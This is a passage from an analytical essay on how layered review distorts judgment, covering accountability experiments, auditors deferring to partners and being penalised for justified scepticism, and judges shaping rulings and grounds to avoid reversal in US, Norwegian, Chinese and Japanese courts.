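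*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made predictions from several clues. Process accountability led to better predictions than outcome accountability when people could weigh each clue separately and add up the results, but not when the clues combined in more complicated ways. People tend to handle those more complicated tasks by comparing a new case with ones they remember, and having to explain themselves doesn't seem to improve that kind of judgment. These findings challenged researchers' long-held view that process accountability was generally better.

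Even the advantage in simple tasks may depend on which groups are compared. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, had people estimate how poisonous various bugs were from pictures showing their legs, antennae, wings and spots. In each experiment, one group had to explain some of its judgments at random moments during training. On a 50-point scale, this group's average error on new bugs was 6.2 in both the complicated and simple versions of the task, compared with 5.5 and 5.8 respectively for people who explained nothing. The differences were small, and the statistical analysis did not support the idea that explaining had changed accuracy.

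This does not necessarily contradict de Langhe and colleagues, who compared process accountability with outcome accountability. Hoffmann and colleagues compared process accountability with no accountability. They also paid every participant for accurate answers and gave everyone feedback during training, which may have left little for accountability to improve.

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combined nine experiments and found no significant overall difference in performance between outcome and process accountability. People performed better under process accountability in simple tasks, by 0.96 standard deviations, and better under outcome accountability in complex ones, by 0.48.

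Several problems make those two figures hard to rely on. Results varied widely even among tasks of similar complexity, and only three experiments counted as simple. The list of experiments also contains apparent errors. It shows no participants in one process group and identical group sizes for two unrelated experiments. Its numbers add up to 1,362 participants, although the paper reports 1,080.

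Applying these results directly to layered oversight is also risky. In most of the experiments, a good outcome meant a correct prediction or some other measurable success, not agreement from a higher reviewer. Evidence for outcome accountability therefore does not show that agreement scores work.

Luck is another complication. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) notes that most earlier experiments used stable tasks where chance had little effect on results. Many real reviewers make sensible decisions that turn out badly, and auditors face this problem constantly.

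### Auditors who know the partner's view

Financial auditors check whether a company's accounts are accurate, and they work in layers. Junior staff gather and assess evidence, more senior staff review their files, and a partner takes responsibility for the firm's opinion. Staff at each layer expect to justify their work to the layer above. Peecher (1996), in *The influence of auditors' justification processes on their decisions*, proposed a model of how this expectation affects auditors' decisions and supported it with experimental evidence.

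Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, tested what happens when auditors learn a superior's opinion early. Audit firms were moving toward reviewing work while it was still under way, so junior staff heard their superiors' views sooner. Wilks asked auditors to judge whether a company could stay in business, which is called a going-concern judgment. Some learned the partner's view before evaluating the evidence, and others learned the same view afterwards.

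The auditors who heard the partner's view beforehand rated individual pieces of evidence as more consistent with it. Their overall judgments were also closer to the partner's.

Hearing the partner's opinion first seems to have changed how auditors read the evidence. Both groups had the same evidence and the same opinion from the partner, so anyone who weighed them properly should have reached the same conclusion in either order. A junior auditor may be right to give some weight to a more experienced partner's opinion, but that can't easily explain why the groups differed.

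They may not have been trying to please anyone. An early opinion from a colleague with no power over them might also have influenced how they read the evidence. Whatever the motive, the damage to the firm is similar, because the partner believes a second person has looked at the evidence independently when that person has partly been looking for support for the partner's view.

In a second experiment, Wilks asked whether auditors anticipate this. They expected subordinates to agree with their superiors, but they didn't expect more agreement from subordinates who had heard the superior's view earlier. The manager in the bridge example could correct for an engineer's bias because she knew exactly how he formed his report. Wilks's results suggest that real supervisors would correct too little.

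Auditors also distort evidence when no superior has expressed a view. In *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons*, Russo, Meloy and Wilks (2000) found that auditors and salespeople both interpreted new information as favouring whichever option they already leaned toward, though auditors did so less. Accountability resembling a supervisor's review reduced the distortion somewhat among salespeople but not at all among auditors. The prospect of review may have added little for auditors because they already work under review every day.

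### Supervisors who mark down justified doubt

A superior can make her preferences known without stating them. Suppose a junior auditor notices that a company's sales have grown much faster than its deliveries. Good practice is to investigate, which takes extra hours. Sometimes the auditor finds a misstatement (an error or fraud in the accounts), but often the explanation is innocent.

In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) asked superiors on audit teams to evaluate a staff member who had investigated an issue of this kind. The experimenters varied only whether the investigation uncovered a misstatement, and superiors gave lower ratings when it did not. The researchers call this an outcome effect because the result changed how superiors rated identical judgments and actions.

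The superiors' reaction was partly reasonable. Some auditors may be better than others at telling real problems from false alarms, and finding a misstatement is some evidence of that skill. But the staff member in the experiment had shown an appropriate level of scepticism, and whether an appropriate check finds anything is largely luck.

An invented example shows how much this could discourage checking. Suppose one in ten odd entries conceals a misstatement, checking an entry costs $5,000, and missing a misstatement costs the firm $100,000. The firm should want its auditors to check, since each $5,000 check avoids an expected loss of $10,000. But an auditor who checks will find nothing nine times out of ten, and her rating will suffer each time. If nobody is likely to discover the misstatements she misses, checking helps her rating only if one success raises it more than nine times as much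 as one false alarm lowers it.

Auditors seem to understand the incentive. Brazel and colleagues found that auditors in the field expected their superiors to judge scepticism by its results. An auditor who expects this knows that the partner would prefer her to leave a particular account alone, even if she hasn't heard the partner's opinion of it.

The penalty for finding nothing has proved hard to remove. Staff who consulted their superiors during the investigation received better evaluations, but the penalty remained. Schaefer and Brazel report in *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I* that it remained even when the evaluators had approved the extra work themselves. In a follow-up to the 2016 paper, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) replicated the effect in three studies. They suspected that superiors were reacting to budget overruns, so they formally attributed the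 extra hours to justified scepticism in the audit file, but this did not reduce the penalty.

Rewarding scepticism directly can also backfire. Shipman (2021), writing for North Carolina State University, described three experiments in which Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer studied rewards for justified scepticism that had taken time but uncovered no problem. These rewards could make auditors less sceptical on later tasks that contained warning signs. The auditors saw the reward as better than they had expected and then avoided further risks. Consistent rewards worked better, perhaps because auditors came to see them as normal.

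### Keeping the first judgment independent

The simplest remedy, as in the bridge example, is for the higher reviewer to keep her view to herself until the lower reviewer has finished. In an audit firm, the partner could explain at the start what counts as good evidence but give no opinion on the client until staff have evaluated the file. The firm should make this a rule, because Wilks found that auditors underestimate the effect of speaking early.

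A partner who waits to share an opinion can't steer junior staff away from a mistake before they have spent a week on it. Silence also becomes less effective over time, because an examiner who has received fifty returned files can tell from them what the federal reviewer thinks. Assigning reviewers at random would make one reviewer's leanings less useful to her, but it would not conceal leanings that all the reviewers share.

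Managers at a multinational financial firm normally saw employees' ratings of themselves before rating them. According to the Harvard Kennedy School, a software fault in 2016 hid the self-ratings for a year. Kristal, Bohnet and Hauser found that managers' ratings then matched the self-ratings less closely, so hiding them did make the managers more independent. But the managers relied on previous years' ratings instead, and the gaps between racial groups and between men and women did not change. The hidden opinions were those of the people being evaluated, not of a higher reviewer, but a lower reviewer who remembers earlier reviews could rely on them in the same way.

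Managers who must justify ratings to their own employees know the employees want high ones, and Sluga notes that managers often raise the ratings as a result. Sluga suggests making these managers also answer to a second audience with different preferences, such as a committee that compares ratings across managers. This gives managers a reason to consider both sides, although they may also learn to aim for whatever the committee will pass.

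A second remedy is to record the lower reviewer's verdict before she has any contact with the higher reviewer about the case. She can still change her mind, but the organisation can see that she did and, over many cases, can check whether her first or second verdicts were right more often. The record also prevents her from later believing that she agreed with the higher reviewer all along.

The 1989 experiment gives this idea some support but also shows its main danger. People who stated their positions first hardly moved toward their listener, but they wrote simpler and more one-sided thoughts. A reviewer who has signed a first verdict may defend it when she should be listening. Participants who committed themselves anonymously did not start thinking more simply, which suggests the organisation should hide first verdicts from whoever decides on promotions. However, no experiment described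 here tested that arrangement.

The verdict should also come after the reviewer has studied the evidence. The participants who stated their positions first had little time to think, and rushing a disability claim is a poor way to protect independence. Recording a verdict early also doesn't help if the examiner has already learned the reviewer's habits, because she can record the answer she expects to be upheld.

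The outcome effect suggests a third remedy, grading the lower reviewer's procedure as well as the result. An auditor who followed up a real warning sign would then get credit even if she found nothing. Asking superiors to be fair probably won't be enough, since they marked down investigations they had approved. Having someone grade the decision to investigate before anyone knows the findings would probably work better.

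Process grading can easily turn into box-ticking. Schaefer and Brazel describe a survey by Westermann and colleagues in which auditors reported that inspections and reviews of their working papers increased their scepticism, while excessive documentation reduced it. An auditor who spends the afternoon documenting that she considered every risk has less time to investigate the one that worries her, and she may write the papers to please whoever reads them.

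Strict procedures can also discourage good departures from the rules. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, distinguish between following rules too closely and straying too far from them. An organisation that prevents one of these errors may encourage the other. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* describes a similar trade-off, in which process accountability gives managers more control and outcome accountability leaves more room for innovation. Combining the two may soften the trade-off, but the people who grade the procedure have opinions too. If junior auditors learn that a particular manager likes to see three alternative explanations in every file, they will supply three, even if the second and third aren't worth considering.

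## Whether judges decide cases to avoid reversal

Courts are a good place to look for review-proofing outside the laboratory. Judges' decisions are public, higher courts overturn some of them, and the records go back decades. Some courts also assign appeals to judges at random, so researchers can compare similar cases that went to different reviewers.

Most of the research covers the US federal courts. A district judge decides a case first, usually alone. The losing side can appeal to one of 13 courts of appeals, known as circuit courts, where three judges normally hear the appeal. The Supreme Court can review the result, but it chooses only 70 to 80 cases a year. A circuit judge is therefore a higher reviewer relative to the district judge and a lower reviewer relative to the Supreme Court.

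### What a reversal measures

Since review-proofing does harm only when the higher reviewer is wrong, it matters how closely reversals track real mistakes.

Newman (1992), in *A Study of Appellate Reversals*, sorted the rulings that one circuit court made over two years on appeals from district courts. Newman, a judge on that court and a former trial judge, began the study after a district judge complained at a workshop about the national reversal rate of about 14 percent. The district judge said the rate proved that either trial judges were making too many errors or circuit judges were reversing decisions that weren't wrong, but Newman replied that it proved neither.

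Newman's court changed the trial judge's decision, at least in part, in 491 of 2,025 rulings, or 24 percent. In 170 of these, the two courts disagreed about a point of state law or about the meaning of a document, most often a federal statute. The court rejected a finding of fact as clearly wrong in only 7, and only 9 concerned evidence that the judge should have admitted or kept out. Newman concluded that the overwhelming majority of the reversals came from disagreements over reasonably debatable points of law. He admitted that he was not neutral, because he had taken part in nearly a quarter of them.

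When the law is debatable, the result can depend on who hears the appeal. *Judges Judging Judges* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2024) analysed more than 400,000 federal appeals from 1985 to 2020. It classified judges by the party of the president who nominated them and treated panel assignment as random. The table gives the paper's estimated reversal rates for published decisions after 2000.

| Panel | Trial judge nominated by a Republican | Trial judge nominated by a Democrat |
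|---|---|---|
| Three Republican nominees | About 39% | About 40% |
| Three Democratic nominees | About 48% | About 46% |

The panel's own politics accounts for most of the variation. Panels' favouritism towards trial judges from their own side adds only about one and a half points, although Cohen and Dehejia found more favouritism in ideological disputes. They found no significant favouritism before 2000, and neither did earlier studies with smaller samples.

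Because chance decides which panel hears a case, the quality of the trial judge's work can't explain the nine-point difference in the first column. A judge who hears many cases will get some lenient panels and some harsh ones, so part of this luck will average out. But a Republican nominee in a circuit full of Democratic nominees will be reversed more often than an equally good judge elsewhere, however many cases she hears.

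The identity of the trial judge can also affect how a circuit court reads a ruling. *Appellate Court Supervision in the Federal Judiciary*, a study of published civil rights appeals from 1971 to 1999, found that circuit courts were more likely to uphold decisions that went against the trial judge's own presumed preferences. A ruling for an employer may look more convincing when it comes from a judge who usually sides with workers. This is a sensible use of limited information, but it means that two judges who write the same decision can face different risks of reversal.

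Larger reviewing panels also reverse more often, according to Halberstam's *Trial and Error*. The highest courts of US states have five, seven or nine judges. In over 20,000 decisions from 1995 to 1998, five-judge courts reversed 28 percent of the rulings they reviewed. Seven-judge courts were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to reverse than five-judge courts, and nine-judge courts were 9 to 10 points more likely than seven-judge courts. States differ in many other ways, so Halberstam also examined about 5,000 decisions by smaller groups of judges within the same high courts. Each additional judge in these groups raised the chance of reversal by 2 points.

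Halberstam argues that more reversals mean worse review. Let a be the probability that the lower court was correct, and c the probability that the panel rules correctly. The panel can reverse by overturning a correct decision or by overturning a wrong one, so:

Probability of reversal = a(1 − c) + (1 − a)c

If panels are right more than half the time and reverse less than half the time, the judges they review must also be right more than half the time. A less accurate panel then reverses more often. If the judges are right 80 percent of the time, a panel that is right 90 percent of the time reverses 26 percent of their decisions. A panel that is right 80 percent of the time reverses 32 percent, and half of those reversals are mistakes.

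This argument assumes that panels are equally good at preserving correct decisions and repairing wrong ones (S = R). Suppose instead that a small panel preserves 95 percent of correct decisions but repairs only half of the wrong ones. It reverses 14 percent of decisions and is right 86 percent of the time. Suppose also that a larger panel preserves 92 percent and repairs 85 percent. It reverses about 23 percent and is right about 91 percent of the time. The larger panel reverses more because it is better at finding mistakes. We can't tell from reversal rates alone which account is true.

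Reviewers may also reverse too little. Edwards (2019) reports in *Why Appeals Courts Rarely Reverse Lower Courts* that US appeal courts uphold roughly 90 percent of the rulings they review. To test whether this reflects good trial judges or timid reviewers, Edwards ran an experiment with law students and political science majors that randomly varied which side had won in the lower court. The side that had won below did better on appeal. Edwards estimates that this bias may inflate the rate at which courts uphold decisions by as much as 7 percent. However, students may be more deferential than experienced judges, and the law often requires appeal courts to defer, especially on questions of fact.

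A judge trying to minimise reversals would behave somewhat differently from one trying to decide cases correctly. For instance, she would pay attention to the politics of her circuit, which a judge interested only in the law would ignore.

### A test based on the chance of review

Klein and Hume (2003), in *Fear of Reversal as an Explanation of Lower Court Compliance*, asked whether circuit judges follow the Supreme Court because they fear reversal. The Court can't reverse a decision without reviewing it, and circuit judges know roughly which kinds of case it tends to take. If fear of reversal explains their compliance, they should follow the Court's preferences most closely where review is most likely and follow their own more freely elsewhere.

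Klein and Hume studied 450 police-search cases that circuit courts decided between 1961 and 1990, 15 from each year. For each case, they predicted how the Supreme Court would have ruled, using a statistical model based on facts such as where the search took place and whether the police had a warrant. The circuit court reached the predicted result in 354 cases, or 78.7 percent.

Klein and Hume then estimated how likely the Supreme Court would have been to review each case if the circuit court had ruled against the Supreme Court's preferences. Review was more likely if the district judge had published an opinion, if all the circuit's judges had heard the case together, or if circuits disagreed about the law. It was less likely in years when circuit courts decided many cases, because the Supreme Court had more cases to choose from. The table below combines some of their categories.

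| Estimated chance of Supreme Court review | Cases | Circuit court reached the predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 52 | 96% |
| 10–30% | 301 | 79% |
| 30–50% | 21 | 71% |
| 50–80% | 67 | 69% |
| Over 80% | 9 | 56% |

The pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if judges feared reversal. After adjusting for the judges' ideology and for how strongly the facts pointed to one result, Klein and Hume estimated that raising the chance of review from 10 to 50 percent lowered the chance of the predicted result by about 6 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise, and they attached little importance to its direction. The paper reports 52 cases with a chance of review below 10 percent but also gives 12 percent as the lowest estimated chance. These figures are inconsistent, but compliance doesn't rise with the chance of review even when those cases are excluded.

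Circuit courts decided 2,681 cases in 1961 and 19,322 in 1990, so the Supreme Court became much less likely to review any given decision. Judges who feared reversal should therefore have become more willing to depart from the Court's views. Klein and Hume's best estimate is that judges in 1990 were 2 percent less likely to rule as the Court would have, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

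One result did fit the theory. Circuits that the Supreme Court had recently reversed unusually often were more likely to follow it. A circuit at the 80th percentile for recent reversals was about 4 percentage points more likely to do so than one at the 20th. But a circuit's record of reversals did not help predict which cases the Court would take next, so a judge who feared reversal would have had little reason to respond to it. The judges in those circuits may simply have learned more about what the Court wanted.

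The test can detect a fear of reversal only if the fear rises and falls with the chance of review, so it can't detect a fear that has become a habit. A circuit judge who hated being overruled early in her career might now ask in every case what the Supreme Court would do. She would comply just as often in obscure cases as in famous ones.

Another difficulty is that the cases most likely to reach the Supreme Court often involve unsettled law, so a circuit judge who wants to avoid reversal may not know how the Court would rule. Klein and Hume reply that the result of a search dispute is usually predictable from its facts, even when the legal question is new. They also adjusted for how confident they were in their own predictions.

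Their predictions may still have been less accurate in unusual cases, which could hide extra compliance. Suppose circuit judges follow the Court's true preference in 85 percent of routine cases and 90 percent of unusual ones, while the model identifies that preference correctly in 90 percent of routine cases and 75 percent of unusual ones. If the errors are independent, measured compliance is 78 percent in routine cases and 70 percent in unusual ones, even though actual compliance is higher in the unusual ones. This objection does little to explain the caseload result, since a growing number of appeals doesn't make any particular search dispute harder to predict.

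Klein and Hume suspect that fear of reversal affects some decisions, but they found that it can't account for the high overall level of compliance with the Supreme Court. They suggest that busy judges save time by asking how federal courts normally decide such cases, and that most judges want to make legally sound decisions. A judge with either motive would usually agree with the Supreme Court without thinking about whether it might reverse her.

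An earlier study by Cross and Tiller, which Klein and Hume describe, shows that behaviour with other causes can easily look like fear of reversal. Circuit judges were more willing to accept a government agency's view that they disliked when one member of the panel had opposing politics. Fear of reversal could explain this, because that member could have alerted the Supreme Court by writing a dissent. But the Court was conservative in those years, so the effect should have been stronger among liberal judges, and it was stronger among conservatives.

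### Reviewers closer to the judge

A circuit judge can expect the Supreme Court to review almost none of her decisions, but the losing party can appeal any final ruling by a district judge. Klein and Hume themselves thought trial judges might take the threat of reversal more seriously.

*Strategic Anticipation and the Hierarchy of Justice in U.S. District Courts* (Randazzo, 2008) supports that suspicion. Randazzo analyzed district court decisions from 1925 to 1996 that circuit courts later reviewed, using a statistical model in which the district judge looks ahead to the appeal. The circuit court's anticipated response constrained the district judges' decisions.

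There are at least two reasons for caution. A district judge in a liberal circuit may rule as the circuit would like because the law requires her to follow its liberal precedents. The sample also contains only cases that went to appeal, so it omits any in which the judge anticipated the circuit court so well that the losing party gave up.

In *The hierarchical influence of courts of appeals on district courts*, Boyd studied cases from 29 district courts that ended between 2000 and 2004. Circuit courts had reversed these cases and sent them back. Such cases are useful for studying how higher courts influence trial judges, but they can't easily show whether a judge shapes her first decision to avoid reversal. A judge who gets a case back already knows what the higher court thinks of it and must follow its ruling, so if she complies, she may only be obeying an order.

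District judges can also protect themselves without changing who wins. Halberstam describes a 2012 study in which Choi, Gulati and Posner found that district judges published fewer but better opinions when their circuit's panels were unpredictable. A reversal damages a judge's reputation more if the original opinion was public, so unpredictability seems to have made judges more careful about what they published, which is partly a benefit of review. The study also suggested that unpredictability led to more reversals overall, despite this extra care.

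A circuit's full membership can rehear a case that three of its judges decided, so panels face review by their own colleagues as well as by the Supreme Court. *Strategic Anticipation of En Banc Review in the US Courts of Appeals* covers search cases from 1953 to 2010, the same area of law that Klein and Hume studied. Panels were less likely to limit or criticise a precedent when the full circuit was more sympathetic to it. This finding concerns how judges treated earlier cases in their opinions, and they may have decided the cases before them the same way regardless.

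Klein and Hume also describe Van Winkle's 1997 study of judges' votes. Judges in their circuit's ideological minority were more likely to vote according to their leanings when they had allies on the panel. When outnumbered, they dissented less often than judges from the majority did. They may have wanted to avoid drawing the full circuit's attention, but they may also have found their colleagues persuasive or decided that a dissent wasn't worth the trouble.

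Judges show more signs of adjusting their decisions where the reviewer is close and review is a real prospect. But closeness also brings more binding precedent, more conversation and more chances to learn, and these studies can't fully separate those influences from fear of reversal.

### What judges do after a reversal

The best causal evidence comes from Norway. *Feedback and Learning* (Bhuller and Sigstad, 2025) uses the random assignment of criminal cases to both trial judges and appeal panels. Some panels reverse more readily than others, so two trial judges can impose the same sentence in similar cases and get different results on appeal by chance. Comparing the sentences they impose afterwards shows the effect of the reversal.

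Judges who had a sentence reversed shifted their later sentences in the direction of the reversal. If the appeal panel thought prison was too harsh, for example, the judge became less likely to send defendants in unrelated cases to prison.

Judges responded more strongly to a reversal when their initial opinions were weaker and when the reversal carried a stronger signal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining beliefs with new evidence, predicts both. Suppose a judge's view of how severe the sentence for some offence should be has an average squared error of 1. She learns one panel's view from a reversal, and that view has an average squared error of 3. If the errors are independent, she should move a quarter of the way toward the panel's view, which reduces her average squared error to 0.75. A new judge whose own view has an average squared error of 3 should move halfway.

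Bhuller and Sigstad found that judges moved further than Bayes' rule would justify. In the example, if the first judge moves halfway when she should move a quarter of the way, her average squared error is 1, the same as if she had ignored the reversal. If she moves further still, her error is larger than that. These numbers are invented and don't indicate how large the overreaction was in Norway, but the example shows how a judge can respond to useful feedback without becoming more accurate.

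Learning and appeasement don't correspond neatly to the justified and excess parts of the response. A judge who cares only about avoiding reversal still has to learn what appeal judges will accept, so she too should respond more when she is unsure and when the signal is strong. A judge who cares only about justice might overreact because the reversal was recent and unpleasant.

Because panels are random, a judge who has been reversed has little reason to appease the panel that reversed her. Different judges will probably hear her next appeal. If she wants to be upheld, she should aim for what the average appeal judge thinks, and one reversal is limited evidence of that. Overreacting to it is therefore a poor way to avoid another reversal or to find the right sentence.

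Comparing cases with different chances of appeal would be more informative. A judge who has changed her mind about prison should also change her sentences in cases that neither side is likely to appeal, while a judge who only fears reversal has no reason to. Until someone makes this comparison, learning with some overreaction seems the more natural explanation, because it doesn't assume that judges impose sentences they believe are wrong. The motive makes little difference to defendants, whose chance of going to prison depends partly on which panel happened to hear someone else's appeal.

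### Whether reversals harm careers

Federal judges in the United States serve for life and keep their salary when they are reversed, so it isn't obvious why they would fear reversal.

Judges often say they don't decide cases to avoid reversal. Klein and Hume cite research from 1978 and 1981 in which federal trial and appellate judges gave little weight to how a higher court might react. Newman recalled that, as a trial judge, he would have been chagrined if the circuit court had reversed him for leaving out a required jury instruction. If it had merely disagreed with him on a close question of law, he would perhaps have been disappointed, "but not the slightest bit distressed." Judges may understate a motive that sounds unprofessional. But if Newman is typical, judges most dislike reversals that expose carelessness, and fear of those should improve their work.

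Promotion is the most obvious career motive. In *The Determinants of Judicial Promotion*, Davidson, Lera and Mahari (2026) followed 2,588 district judges since 1930. Presidents promoted 232 of them, about one in eleven, to circuit courts. The researchers estimated each judge's yearly odds of promotion from age, experience, education, politics and previous decisions.

A judge whose reversal rate was one standard deviation above average had about 15 percent lower odds of promotion. For a judge with an average chance of promotion, this would reduce the annual probability from 0.64 percent to about 0.55 percent. A judge's odds were about eight times as high when the sitting president was from the same party as the president who appointed her. Going from the highest reversal rate in the data to the lowest would raise her odds only a little more than threefold, assuming the estimate holds over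 that whole range.

Publishing many opinions was also more strongly associated with promotion than avoiding reversal was. Judges whose output was one standard deviation higher had about 43 percent higher odds of promotion. A judge who leaves opinions unpublished to protect her reputation, as Choi and colleagues' findings suggest some do, might therefore be hurting her own chances.

The link with reversals is not very robust. An earlier study of 2001 to 2012 found none, and neither did Davidson and colleagues when they looked only at those years. They think the main reason is that the shorter period contains too few promotions.

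The reason for the link is also unclear. Presidents and their advisers may avoid judges who make mistakes, or they may hold any reversal against a judge, deserved or not. Only the second possibility gives a judge a career reason to avoid a reversal she thinks would be wrong.

Davidson and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using the random assignment of appeal panels. A judge assigned harsher panels will be reversed more often without being any worse at her job. If presidents count all reversals equally, these unlucky judges should win fewer promotions. The estimate was in the opposite direction but far from statistically significant (p = 0.29). This part of the analysis included only 116 promotions, and panel harshness was a fairly weak predictor of a judge's reversals. The researchers consider the results consistent with presidents discounting reversals caused by bad luck,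 but the analysis could also have missed a moderate penalty for unlucky judges.

Better evidence exists that judges respond to the people who control promotion. Davidson and colleagues cite research on circuit judges with a realistic chance of joining the Supreme Court. While a seat was vacant, these judges ruled more often for the federal government and more often in line with the president's preferences. Other circuit judges did not change how they ruled. The judges who changed were responding to a president who could promote them, not a court that could overrule them, so this isn't fear of reversal. But it suggests that judges with life tenure still care about an evaluator's opinion when a large reward is within reach.

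### Courts where a reversal can bring punishment

In many countries, judges join the judiciary early in their careers and depend on court administrators for their postings and promotions. A reversal can matter much more to them than to an American judge with life tenure.

In 2009, the legal scholar Carl Minzner described an especially strong incentive for Chinese judges to avoid reversal. Courts disciplined judges for "incorrectly decided" cases, and a reversal could lead to a fine or a worse evaluation even for an ordinary legal error made in good faith. Judges could protect themselves by asking a higher court how to rule before they ruled.

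In the bridge example, the engineer earned more by relying on a rumour about the manager's estimate. A judge who asks the higher court for instructions learns its answer directly, so she can be almost certain of agreeing with it, whatever she thinks of the case. The losing party can still appeal, but to a court that has already helped decide the case. The first judge no longer provides an independent opinion, and her resulting low reversal rate is not evidence that her decisions are correct.

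Asking a senior court for advice can be useful when, for example, a judge in a small town faces a legal question she has never seen before. The advice could spare both parties a mistaken judgment and a year of appeals. But a penalty for reversal makes her ask even when she could have worked out the answer herself, and gives her a reason to accept advice she believes is wrong.

In 2015, the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, narrowed judges' liability for wrong decisions to deliberate violations of the law and gross negligence with serious consequences. Its rules also protected judges whose decisions were changed in a retrial because of a reasonable disagreement about what the law meant. These rules remove much of the formal reason to seek instructions, but a judge may still prefer to ask if her superiors continue to consider reversals when they evaluate her.

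Japan shows that judges can be penalized for something other than being reversed. A central secretariat there decides where judges work, and a bad posting can set a career back by years. In 2001, Mark Ramseyer and Eric Rasmusen reported that, among 321 Japanese judges, those who acquitted defendants had worse careers afterwards. The judges whose careers suffered had mostly acquitted on statutory or constitutional grounds, often in politically charged cases. Judges who acquitted because the prosecution had charged the wrong person did not suffer. A Japanese judge who wanted to protect her career would therefore have had little reason to convict people she thought were innocent, though she might have hesitated to declare a law unconstitutional.

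The Norwegian study, which used random assignment, shows that reversals influence judges' later decisions. There is much less evidence that judges in independent courts commonly rule against their own view of the law to avoid being overruled. Klein and Hume's results count against this idea for circuit judges facing the Supreme Court, and the evidence for district judges has other possible explanations. The idea is more plausible where a judge can lose money or a good posting over a ruling and can find out beforehand what her superiors want. Even there, researchers cannot easily tell how many decisions become less accurate as a result, because they can usually compare a judge's ruling only with what another judge decided or would have decided.

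## Making a decision hard to overturn through grounds, wording and paperwork

A judge who expects a hostile appeal court can often still reach the result she wants by deciding on grounds that appeal courts rarely disturb, or by writing her opinion so that it offers little to attack. Such appellate-proofing doesn't change who wins, so studies of whether judges change outcomes to avoid reversal won't detect it.

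### Questions of law and findings of fact

US appeals courts review some parts of a trial judge's decision more strictly than others. They decide questions of law without giving the judge's answer any special weight. They overturn a finding of fact only for "clear error", which means they are firmly convinced the judge made a mistake. If the evidence allows two views, the judge's choice between them stands. They review many judgment calls for "abuse of discretion", which also gives the judge some leeway.

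Appeal judges have good reasons to defer to trial judges on facts, as Hinkle, Martin and colleagues (2012) explain in *A Positive Theory and Empirical Analysis of Strategic Word Choice*. The trial judge watched the witnesses testify, while appeal judges have only documents and would need a lot of time to work out the truth from them. A finding of fact also settles only one case, while a ruling on the law guides later ones.

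But deference lets a trial judge protect a contested decision by basing it on a finding of fact. Suppose she believes a company dismissed a worker because of his race. She could rule that the discrimination statute covers a kind of conduct no court has considered before, or she could find that the manager's explanation was untrue. The ruling on the statute would help other workers, but an appeal court could reject it just by reading the statute differently. The finding would help only this worker, but it is much harder to overturn. Only a handful of the reversals Newman counted rejected a finding of fact.

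Tiller and Spiller's *Strategic Instruments* (1999) models how courts and agencies use such choices to protect their policies from review. In their model, a judge who shares the higher court's politics can safely rule on the law and set a precedent. A judge who expects opposition should rely on facts or procedure, even though this gives up some influence over later cases.

Smith and Tiller (2002) tested the theory in *The Strategy of Judging*, using circuit court reviews of US Environmental Protection Agency decisions from 1981 to 1993. A court that wants to strike down an agency's decision can hold that the agency misread the statute or that its reasoning was inadequate. Under the theory, the second ground is harder to overturn because it depends mostly on the facts of the case. The theory predicts that judges choose such grounds more often when a decision moves policy toward their own preferences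 than when it moves policy away. Smith and Tiller concluded that strategy systematically influenced the judges. However, a judge who dislikes a policy may also sincerely find the agency's reasoning weak, which would produce a similar pattern.

A judge can also give several grounds for the same result. Some circuit judges reportedly "certproof" their decisions this way, writing long and complicated opinions so that the Supreme Court will prefer to take a simpler case. Extra grounds help protect the decision even if the higher court does take the case. If the court has an independent 30 percent chance of rejecting each of three grounds, it will reject all three less than 3 percent of the time. Three independent grounds may also make the result more likely to be right.

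### Adjustments and departures in sentencing

The most detailed evidence on choice of grounds comes from federal sentencing. The US Sentencing Guidelines, which were mandatory until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005, gave judges a range of prison terms. A judge found the range on a grid, using the defendant's criminal history and an "offence level" that started from the crime of conviction.

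She could change the range in two ways. An adjustment moved the offence level up or down because of some fact about the crime. For instance, she could subtract two levels if the defendant played a "minor" part and four if he played a "minimal" one. Each level changed the minimum sentence by about 10 to 15 percent. Appeal courts reviewed her findings on such facts only for clear error. A departure took the sentence outside the range. To depart, she had to conclude that the case involved unusual circumstances the guidelines had not taken into account. This was partly a question of law, and appeal courts examined it more strictly.

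*Strategic Judging Under the United States Sentencing Guidelines* (Schanzenbach and Tiller 2005, published in a journal in 2007) analysed 365,062 sentences from 1992 to 2001. It measured how the politics of the lower and higher courts compared, which Smith and Tiller had assumed. The records did not name the sentencing judge, so Schanzenbach and Tiller looked at how sentences changed as the share of each district's judges appointed by Democratic presidents changed. They called a circuit Democratic if Democratic presidents had appointed most of its judges.

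For violent, theft and drug crimes, they estimated that an all-Democratic bench would give sentences about seven months shorter than an all-Republican one, against an average sentence of 70 months. But when they compared defendants with the same offence level after adjustments, they found no significant political difference. Judges had apparently acted on much of their disagreement about punishment when finding the facts, so their sentences looked normal for the offence levels they had chosen.

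The table shows how many months shorter sentences would be with an all-Democratic bench. The figures for adjustments exclude all cases with a departure, and those for departures exclude cases in which prosecutors asked for leniency because the defendant had helped them.

| | Adjustments (mostly fact) | Departures (partly law) |
|---|---|---|
| Republican circuit | 7.0 months | 1.7 months |
| Democratic circuit | 12.4 months | 8.2 months |
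| Extra gap in a Democratic circuit | 5.3 months | 6.6 months |
| Margin of error on the extra gap | ±7.0 months | ±5.7 months |

Schanzenbach and Tiller concluded that judges used adjustments whichever party dominated the circuit, but made large departures only when the circuit was friendly. The first row supports them, since it shows a clear political gap in adjustments under a Republican circuit but no clear gap in departures. The evidence that a friendly circuit matters more for departures is weaker than they suggest. Under a friendly circuit, the gap widened almost as much for adjustments as for departures, and the main difference is that the estimate for departures was just precise enough to be statistically significant.

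The circuit's politics affected the size of departures but had no significant effect on how often judges made them. Judges may partly have been obeying the circuit courts, which had ruled out some departures, including some based on family responsibilities or rehabilitation after arrest. The study also doesn't show that any judge made a finding she thought was false. The line between a "minor" and a "minimal" part in a crime is vague, so two honest judges can disagree about it.

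### Hedges and intensifiers

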